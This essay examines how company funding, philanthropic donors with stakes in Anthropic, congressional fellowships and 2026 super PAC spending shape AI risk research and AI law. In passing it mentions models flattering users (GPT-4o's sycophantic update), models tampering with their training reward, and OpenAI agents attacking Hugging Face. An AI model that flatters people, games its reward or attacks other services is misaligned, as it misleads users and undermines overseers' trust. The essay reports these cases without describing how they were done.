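Strauss and colleagues counted papers that companies wrote but left out those they only funded. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) looked for company funding in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Its data end in 2022, so they cover almost nothing after the release of ChatGPT.

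Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10 per cent of the papers, while governments and non-profit organisations funded 51 per cent. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4 per cent of those with public or non-profit money. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the two groups had to clear different bars. The figures match each group's h5-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each, divided by the number of papers in the group:

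- company-funded: 570 ÷ 4,801 ≈ 12 per cent
- public or non-profit: 893 ÷ 25,190 ≈ 4 per cent

A company-funded paper therefore counted as highly cited with 570 citations, while one with public money needed 893.

The paper's title also says that company-funded research is more insular, but the evidence for this is weak. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than other papers cited them. This tendency to cite within the same funding group was even stronger among publicly funded papers and among papers with no funding.

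Company-funded research gets more attention, but the funding may not be the reason. Companies release software and datasets that many researchers use and cite, and they may choose to fund people who are already well known. Gnewuch and Ruas did not sort the papers by the risks they covered, so their results cannot show that company money favours one theory over another.

Acknowledgements also omit much funding. In their study of social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with the CVs of academics who had served as journal editors. The public records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

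Companies also give researchers computing power. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) studied 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited large AI models. Researchers who acknowledged credits for companies' cloud services were less likely to work with open-weight models. The credits may have led them to use closed models, or researchers who already wanted closed models may have applied for the credits. In either case, a scientist who relies on a company's closed model needs the company's permission to keep using it.

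Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 academics in the United States, Britain and Australia between May 2022 and March 2023 for *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (2024). Some said they had changed their research to match what companies wanted. Others kept their plans but described them in terms that industry would like. One said they would "look more like a traditional humanities scholar" if left to follow their own interests.

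Much of the pressure came from governments and universities. National funders wanted research with practical "impact", which often meant a partnership with a company, and academics on insecure contracts could not easily ignore that demand. An interviewee in the humanities or social sciences said that as national funders cut support for the humanities, large companies were announcing that they needed AI ethicists. Scholars then began "rebranding themselves" as researchers in AI ethics.

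That account complicates the claim that company money deprives the present-harms theory of support. Companies helped to create a market for scholars of ethics, though possibly for scholars less critical of industry than the companies' critics would like. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier research which found that 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. Interviews with people who adapted also leave out anyone who refused to adapt and left the field.

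### The split between safety and ethics

Money could also be a cause of the separation between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller, who measured that separation, mention separate funding streams among the causes, but they had no data on who paid whom.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the few links between the safety and ethics camps are fragile. In their co-author network, the best-connected 1 per cent of researchers lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between a safety specialist and an ethics specialist. But the figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so the network would depend on a few prolific authors even if the two camps did not exist.

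Another of their measures gives better evidence of a split. A chain of up to five co-author links connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. The camps are further apart than they would be by chance, but not enormously.

Differences in training may have produced much of that distance. Engineers complain that recommendations about justice are hard to turn into changes to a model, an objection Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. In Bo and colleagues' survey, technical researchers were the least likely to collaborate with other disciplines. A company may also prefer research its engineers can use, in which case tractability and commercial interest would favour the same projects. Finding out whether money widened the split would require tracking whether researchers changed collaborators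 after receiving a grant.

### What outsiders cannot see

A university that wants to study deployed AI may be unable to, because companies hold the records of what users ask, how models answer, what safety incidents occur, and how models perform in internal tests. Strauss and colleagues note that outsiders must rely on incidents that reach the press and a few collections of old conversations. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, add that computing power and skilled engineers have moved to private laboratories, which makes it harder for universities to check or dispute what companies report.

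Company interests can therefore be one cause of the lack of data. If companies withhold the records because the records might reveal bias or invite lawsuits, their interests limit what universities can study, even if no one pays a researcher or asks for a particular conclusion. Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold them, since people tell chatbots private things. Anthropic has built a tool called Clio that summarises how people use its chatbot while protecting their privacy, but according to Strauss and colleagues it did not cover businesses that use the model through their own software.

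Outsiders also cannot tell which results a company withheld. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several important accounts at once. Facebook had acted during a surge in hate speech that was likely to subside anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no paper in which Facebook reported a failed measure, so the company may have made earlier attempts that it did not report.

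### Findings that embarrass the company

Some companies publish research on the faults of their own products. Anthropic has published papers on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear, and on models that tamper with the system that rewards them during training. It has also reported that criminals used its model Claude to commit recruitment fraud and develop malicious software. Strauss and colleagues counted 6 company papers and 16 university papers on persuasion, flattery and related behaviour, but the company papers had 581 citations and the university papers had 198.

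Self-interest could explain a company's silence about a problem, but it could equally explain disclosure if such papers serve as advertising. Comparing problems that a company can fix cheaply with those it cannot would be more informative. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that asbestos companies concealed the danger of their product when no remedy would have preserved their profits. If AI companies are doing the same, they should publish freely about faults that better training can fix and say much less about harms that come from heavy use of the product.

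Sycophancy is a borderline case because training can reduce it, but some users enjoy it. In spring 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and users complained that it agreed with almost anything. OpenAI then published an account of its mistakes. Trials with users had looked good, and the company had released the update despite expert testers' doubts. It had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

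The AI Disclosures Project blames commercial pressure. It also reports Nathan Lambert's opposing view that OpenAI made an honest technical mistake, since the company's culture favours being useful over keeping people hooked. The Project replies that competition for users still made OpenAI hurry. Both sides could be right, because people in a hurry make more honest mistakes. The episode shows that a company can have researchers working on a harm and still release a product without testing for it, so the number of papers it published would be a misleading measure of how seriously it took the problem.

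### Topics compared, conclusions not

There appears to be no study published in 2026 or earlier that compares the conclusions of company-funded and independent research on the same question about AI risk. Existing studies compare topics, citations, the detail of reports or the models researchers used. Researchers often compare conclusions by funding source in medicine, for example in drug trials, but even there, *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* (Roig-Loscertales, 2026) disputes that the differences they find amount to bias.

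Reuel and colleagues found 20 sources in which a developer had published results for its own model alongside results for competitors' models. A study could use these sources to check whether developers' own models do better in those reports than when outsiders run the same tests.

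## Philanthropic money and AI risk research

Several of the largest donors to research on loss of control also invested in Anthropic, so they had a financial stake in an AI company even though foundations don't sell AI products themselves. Grant records show which work these donors funded, but we can't tell from them what researchers would have done without the money.

### What the main funders give

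Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of work on loss of control and misuse. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that it gave more than $1 billion in 2025 to causes that also include malaria and farm animals. Its grants for technical research on AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, also counts Coefficient's other published grants on AI risk and arrives at about $400 million for 2025. (Justen's total of $530 million for all years must be older or narrower.)

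The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. It expected to give out $34.92 million in its 2025 round, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). About $29 million went to AI, by the count in *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025).

Work on the present harms of AI has a newer source of money in Humanity AI, a coalition formed by ten American foundations. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced the coalition's promise of $500 million over five years. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the coalition's first large set of grants, awarded in May 2026 and worth just over $18 million.

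The table uses the bulletin's figures for every funder except Humanity AI. Many are guesses from public information, especially those for 2026.

| Funder | Theories its AI grants mostly serve | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Loss of control, misuse | $400m | $1,000m | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | Loss of control, misuse | $60m | $350m | Donors it advises |
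| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Loss of control | $35m | $30m | Tallinn |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Misuse, conflict between AI systems | $30m | $100m | Donors and its own investments |
| OpenAI Foundation | Misuse, loss of control, harm to young people | $0 | $250m | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Humanity AI | Present harms | | $100m, if spread evenly | Ten foundations |

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, is missing from the bulletin. The largest gift it has received came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and was worth more than $600 million on paper at the time.

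Including smaller funders, the bulletin's totals are about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient supplied almost three-quarters of the 2025 money. Economists measure this kind of concentration by squaring each funder's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the sum. The result is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. It is about 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026, so the field is becoming less dependent on one donor but still has very few.

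Donors gave the first two theories over five times Humanity AI's yearly average in 2025, and may give 18 times that average in 2026. These ratios overstate the gap, because Humanity AI's members also make their own grants and many scholars of present harms draw university salaries. The labels are also imprecise. For example, Coefficient offered $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect people's health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). More philanthropic money has not brought a matching share of research, as Roytburg and Miller found about as many conference papers on ethics as on safety.

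Companies spend much more than philanthropies, though they do not publish what they spend on safety research. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested more than $300 billion of capital in 2025, much of it in data centres. Berger writes that some of the people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. All of Coefficient's technical safety grants for 2025 would pay for 157 people at $1 million each. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that five technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, about twice what Tallinn's fund gave away in 2025.

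### How a few donors build a field

A university scientist who is turned down by one foundation can usually keep their salary and apply elsewhere. Researchers worried about existential risk from AI had fewer alternatives because they built much of their field outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes. A single donor's choices therefore mattered more. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical paper, describes the resulting community as dynamic but insular, with "overlapping funding networks".

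MATS, a training programme, shows how a small grant can grow in importance. In 2019 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger, whose wife works at MATS, writes that alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, newcomers copied the methods of whoever ran the most trials. MATS fellows similarly learn from the researchers the programme can afford to support.

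MATS admits only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, so funders evidently did not have to persuade reluctant people to enter the field. But their money gave the programme's staff a large say in which applicants could stay in it.

Donors can also directly select people for their beliefs. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes grants meant to "identify and empower highly capable individuals with a passion" for making advanced AI turn out well. Someone who thinks advanced AI is decades away is unlikely to have that passion. The same grants supported scholarships, career advice and policy institutes, so a student could get all three, including a first job at an institute, from organisations with the same funder.

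Funders influence which problems people work on as well as who works on them. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical grants after publishing a list of research directions it wanted to support. In September 2026 it also called for founders to start new AI safety organisations, through *Project Tailwind*. Berger himself worries about this role and warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors.

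Other funders have tried to involve more people in their grant decisions. Tallinn's fund had twelve people recommend grants in 2025. EA Funds, which is starting a new fund for work on transformative AI, accepts applications from anyone because it expects many of its best grants to go to projects it would not have thought to request. These arrangements help more if the people choosing grants disagree with one another.

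Philanthropists also fund journalists and meetings. A nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is spending $10 million on coverage of AI, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). Humanity AI gave the Pulitzer Center $500,000 to train and connect reporters who cover AI.

Funders of work on AI's present harms build their field in much the same way, with less money. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* describes how the fund brought its grantees together several times in 2025. The fund also paid a legal academic to help them defend fundamental rights as the European Union loosened its technology rules. A €10,000 pot helped several groups work together on problems such as AI surveillance at Hungary's Pride marches.

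### How the community came to share its beliefs

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. As an example, it describes an invented but typical student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, argues on the forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums.

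In their account, these activities reinforce one another. Members spread the community's ideas as they take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes research standards for the field, draws on the study to warn that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and that such a close-knit group may stop noticing its shared mistakes.

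Ahmed and colleagues provide good evidence of how the loss-of-control theory spread, but they did not try to measure how far it would have spread without donors. Established disciplines also recruit students, give prizes and circulate papers among friends.

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, paid for a large new grant programme, the Future Fund, which Ahmed and colleagues think helped bring the community's ideas into the mainstream. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved, but the community kept growing. This suggests that the theory did not depend on this one donor. The test is a rough one, though, because Open Philanthropy was still giving grants and OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month as the bankruptcy, which gave many people a new reason to think about advanced AI.

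### Donor-funded fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro recounts that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation, each with such a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for fellows this way. Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now.

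The first major result was a mild plan for AI policy, which Schumer and his three allies published in May 2024. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) describes the plan as earning headlines for its focus on innovation, although it had a section on guarding against risks. If a fellow could steer a senator's whole approach to AI, we would have expected the plan to focus much more on loss of control. The fellows may still have influenced the section on risks.

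Placements continued through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the main fellowship and started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to it between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures gave 39 per cent of that. The next two largest sums came through charities that pass on other people's donations, so the original donors are hard to identify. By the end of 2025 Horizon had helped more than 150 people move into technology policy, as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. In summer 2026 it was recruiting for the following year, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

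The fellows' later work does not match the critics' fear well. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* links several of them to export controls on advanced chips, which cost American chipmakers sales. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones when buying chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Banks could have wanted the bill anyway, because people who fear falling behind China favour the same controls.

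Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for ideology and leaves their work to the offices that host them. It placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still considers it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funders. His concern about the arrangement is reasonable, whatever the fellows believe. But senators who already worry about AI are more likely to want a fellow who knows about it, so finding such worry in an office with a fellow is weak evidence that the fellow caused it. Comparing offices that hosted fellows with offices that wanted one but did not get one would be more useful.

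### The donors' replies

Donors can answer that they believed in the danger before anyone could profit from it, so their shares in Anthropic cannot have created their beliefs. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, six years before Anthropic was founded, and Ahmed and colleagues trace the AI safety community to the early 2000s. Tallinn helped found Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012.

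The timing test is less helpful for people who entered the field later. Someone who became convinced during a paid fellowship acquired the belief and the financial interest at about the same time. Berger at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He writes that he kept expecting progress to slow, but it didn't. The evidence could well have persuaded him, but so could a decade of working with people who already held the view.

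Another reply is that the donors pay for disagreement. In 2022 the Future Fund estimated a 15 per cent chance that, if people developed human-level AI by 2070, losing control of it would lead to extinction or something nearly as bad. It offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved that estimate down to 7 per cent or up to 35 per cent. Offering the same prize for either change was unusually fair, although the fund itself would have decided whether its estimate had changed, and it collapsed before the contest ended. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund instead lets applicants ask separate panels to consider how their work promotes freedom or fairness, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. This broadens the fund's aims, but a project can promote fairness without challenging the loss-of-control theory.

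The donors' best defence may be that hardly anyone else was funding this research. Berger recalls that very few philanthropists took rapid AI progress seriously when Open Philanthropy began. If he is right, its early grants created new research and took little from work on present harms, which weakens the distraction argument. But with so few other funders, Open Philanthropy also had more power to shape that research.

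This defence is becoming outdated. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs an alignment research programme with £27 million from public bodies, charities and companies, including Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. This gives researchers more funders to choose from, though some of the new funders build the systems that the researchers study.

### Shares in Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, worth $124 million. Moskovitz also invested, as did the organisation now called Macroscopic Ventures and Eric Schmidt, whose foundation funds AI safety research. FTX put in about $500 million the next year. Almost every large early donor to loss-of-control research thus owned part of a leading AI company.

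Good Ventures owns shares in Anthropic and also funds groups that warn about AI and groups that test it. Bass (2026), a critic writing on social media, argues that this has created a "regulatory capture machine". By his figures, which others have not checked, the shares rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. In his view, the groups cannot risk Anthropic failing, and the evaluator METR is effectively on its payroll.

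Bass has found a real conflict of interest, but he goes too far. An evaluator that depends on a shareholder's donations has a reason to go easy on the company, but that is different from being paid by it. Moskovitz also cannot spend a foundation's shares on himself. Bass's reasoning would make even a malaria charity part of the machine. Coefficient has promised the Against Malaria Foundation part of its future equity from AI and biosecurity investments, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The charity now gains when AI companies do well, but it has no evident reason to promote fear of AI.

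More money from investors may soon become donations. Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The founders still have a large financial interest, because a founder whose stake rises by $100 million keeps $20 million. The other $80 million can bring the founder influence and gratitude, or simply help a cause the founder cares about. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

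If their Anthropic shares were driving the donors' choices, we would expect them to avoid funding anyone who wanted to hold the company back. Tallinn's stated priorities do not fit this prediction. They include speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, all of which could reduce the value of his investment. His fund's grants would be better evidence than its stated priorities.

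We would also expect donor-funded evaluators to be harder on Anthropic's competitors. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Coefficient's main donors had a stake in Anthropic, so their financial interest would have favoured a harsh report. Testing whether that interest affected the findings would require comparing how the same evaluators treat similar failures at both companies.

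The shares should also make donations rise and fall with the AI market, and this prediction looks right. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their listings. Anthropic has since done so. Research on loss of control could therefore grow quickly because share prices rose, even if nobody found new evidence for the theory and every donor was sincere. Bass goes too far in saying that this growth is independent of the facts, because investors pay more for AI companies partly because their systems have become more capable, and more capable systems would be more dangerous if the theory is right.

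A crash would reverse the effect. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI. One commenter thought this might not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI stalled. That suggests an innocent reason to hold AI shares, since they pay best if AI keeps advancing, which is when a worried donor would most want money to spend. We would therefore expect sincere donors to own them as well as greedy ones.

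### Who pays for the rival theories

Funders of other theories also have something to gain. Humanity AI gave $500,000 to TechEquity to hold the technology industry accountable, and scholars who receive such grants depend on foundations continuing to believe that deployed AI does serious harm. The coalition gave the same amount to the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016. At least one coalition member also has ties to the industry. The Mozilla Foundation owns the maker of the Firefox browser, which competes with Google for users but earns much of its income from Google.

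The size of these funds helps explain how much research each theory's supporters can do. The normal-technology theory appears to have no fund of similar size, though companies that would benefit from lighter regulation can pay lobbyists themselves.

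## Political spending and AI law

AI investors and executives spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs. These American political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The money came from two networks. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a national law that would override state laws, while Public First wanted stricter safeguards.

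### The two networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it would spend $100 million to elect politicians friendly to AI and would follow the policy positions of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. In its Federal Election Commission filing, Leading the Future (2026) reported raising $50.3 million by the end of that year. Four people gave $50 million of it: Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. By the end of March 2026 the total was $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and the same four people had given 99 per cent of it. Just before the election, Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, put the contributions from the Brockmans, Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm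 at $125 million.

The network passes most of its money to Think Big, which advertises to Democrats, and American Mission, which advertises to Republicans. Its organisers copied this structure from the cryptocurrency industry and share a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Its central body, Public First Action, is also a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret, so we know less about who funds it. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Koltai reports that Anthropic gave it $40 million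 and that it passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. Amodei gave $1 million himself.

Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). That condition may matter less than it seems to, because paying for a nonprofit's other work frees more of other donors' money for campaigns.

The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, wrote that Leading the Future wanted "to quash a philosophical debate" about AI overpowering humanity. The group says that it supports regulation but that Congress should take the lead. When it announced its first target in November 2025, its leaders used the falling-behind theory, arguing that state laws would slow American progress and help China win the AI race.

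Public First's case for safeguards comes closer to the loss-of-control and misuse theories. Carson told CNBC that AI systems have many benefits and dangers, and companies can't "just release them into the wild with no government concern". But his network has also used the falling-behind theory. One of its first advertisements supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to keep advanced chips from foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

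### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a computer engineer who had left the data company Palantir over its work on immigration enforcement. In the New York State Assembly, he sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and promptly report safety incidents. By the time the governor signed it in December 2025, Bores was running in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring.

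According to Citation Needed, the network spent $8.2 million opposing him, which, after rounding, is all it spent opposing candidates nationwide. In the other 49 races it entered, the network only supported candidates.

One of its advertisements mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 to help Bores in 2022, and asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Even this attack relied on voters caring about AI safety. An advertisement from Public First's side, also quoted in News Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), said that Bores had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and had written the RAISE Act in response.

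Bores had rich supporters as well as rich opponents. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million. Another super PAC spent more than $1.7 million to support Bores. Its largest backers were two AI safety workers, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

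According to Sledge, the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, or 42 per cent of their spending on primaries. Stan's figures for the two sides add up to about $23 million. By either count, the AI money supporting Bores was more than one and a half times the AI money opposing him.

He lost on 23 June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who had Nadler's endorsement and had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future saw the author of a law it disliked lose, but the voters did not choose an opponent of AI regulation. The group's attacks may have decided a close race, or Lasher may have won because he had better local support.

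Before the vote, Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. Afterwards he said that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Both could be true, since voters may have heard more about AI because of the fight, while state legislators without an Anthropic investor backing them may have decided to work on other issues. As a defeated candidate, Bores also had a motive to believe that his campaign had achieved something.

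### What the advertisements argued

Most of the networks' advertisements did not argue for any theory of AI risk. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the AI-funded ones often did not mention AI. Think Big told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future paid for both advertisements. Public First's groups also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. An AI-funded advertisement in Oregon praised the Democrat Val Hoyle for standing up to drug companies.

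These advertisements could help elect candidates who held a certain view of AI, but they could hardly have taught voters that view, because they didn't discuss AI. The networks may have avoided the subject because polls showed that many people distrusted AI.

Public First did argue about policy in some places. In Tennessee it promoted Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills on children's online safety and a national AI framework. In Utah it spent more than $950,000 on Representative Celeste Maloy, although she and her Republican opponent, Phil Lyman, had similar views on the state's main AI dispute, a proposed data centre. The network said that Maloy had worked on AI regulation. Lyman suspected that the spending had more to do with Stewart, who had held the seat before Maloy.

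Candidates talked about technology far more than the AI networks did. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found that Democrats and their allies used "tech accountability" messages in 136 races for Congress or governor, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It had found only two advertisements that mentioned large technology companies between 2020 and 2024. The newer advertisements mostly linked data centres and technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption, though some dealt with children's safety, health insurers' use of AI to deny coverage, or the dangers of AI in general. Most of these complaints belong to the present-harms theory. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, so it has a reason to make the trend look large.

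Campaigns usually test a message with voters before paying to broadcast it. If these campaigns did so, their advertisements are better evidence of what voters already believed than of what the advertisements persuaded them to believe. Some Democrats even attacked their opponents over AI money, as in one North Carolina advertisement against the Republican Laurie Buckhout.

### The November results

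Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that the AI industry's super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. The super PAC Leading the Future spent about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other general election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

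Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Public First's Republicans also did badly, so the swing against the party probably explains more of these defeats than the candidates' positions on AI. The local votes against data centres, described earlier, are easier to interpret because they involved no party candidates, though they may not reflect any theory of AI risk.

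A super PAC can still report an impressive record by supporting people who were going to win anyway. Suppose it backs 50 candidates. If 45 of them hold safe seats and each has a 97 per cent chance of winning, while the other five have even chances, we should expect

45 × 0.97 + 5 × 0.5 ≈ 46 wins,

a success rate of 92 per cent, even if the group's money has no effect at all.

The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI groups also mostly avoided close contests in November. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it in safe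 seats, and had just over $20 million left afterwards. Sledge's sources thought the group had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The networks did much better in primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are little known. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, with two primaries still to be held. In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points after a super PAC backed by Brockman spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent. Olszewski said he could not compete with such sums, but a margin that wide suggests his opponent had other advantages too.

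Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing each candidate's result with a forecast made before the spending began, or with the results of similar candidates who received none.

### What election filings leave out

Filings record what a committee paid for, but some payments are still hard to trace. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to The Intercept's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules. The filings also leave out private meetings, promises of future support, and the nonprofits' secret donors.

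Spending figures cannot show what politicians did to avoid an attack. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future's backers wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. If the threat worked perfectly, nobody would propose such rules and the network would spend nothing on punishment. Low spending could therefore mean either that the network was weak or that everyone was afraid of it. Researchers could help distinguish the two by counting the AI bills that state legislators introduced before and after the attack on Bores, and by asking legislators' staff which bills they had abandoned.

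It is also hard to know whether donors changed anyone's mind. Most of the AI spending in Texas went to candidates who had already indicated that they wanted fewer rules for the industry, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). By funding politicians selectively, donors can change which views are represented in Congress without changing any member's views. To show persuasion, someone would need to find lawmakers who changed their positions soon after receiving help and compare them with similar lawmakers who received none.

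### Three state bills

California and New York wrote the loss-of-control and misuse theories into law, but with milder remedies than the bills' sponsors first proposed. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in California in 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, including mass deaths from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and comparable damage from a model acting with little human oversight.

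OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost instead of where people used them, so it would not cover small models used in sensitive settings.

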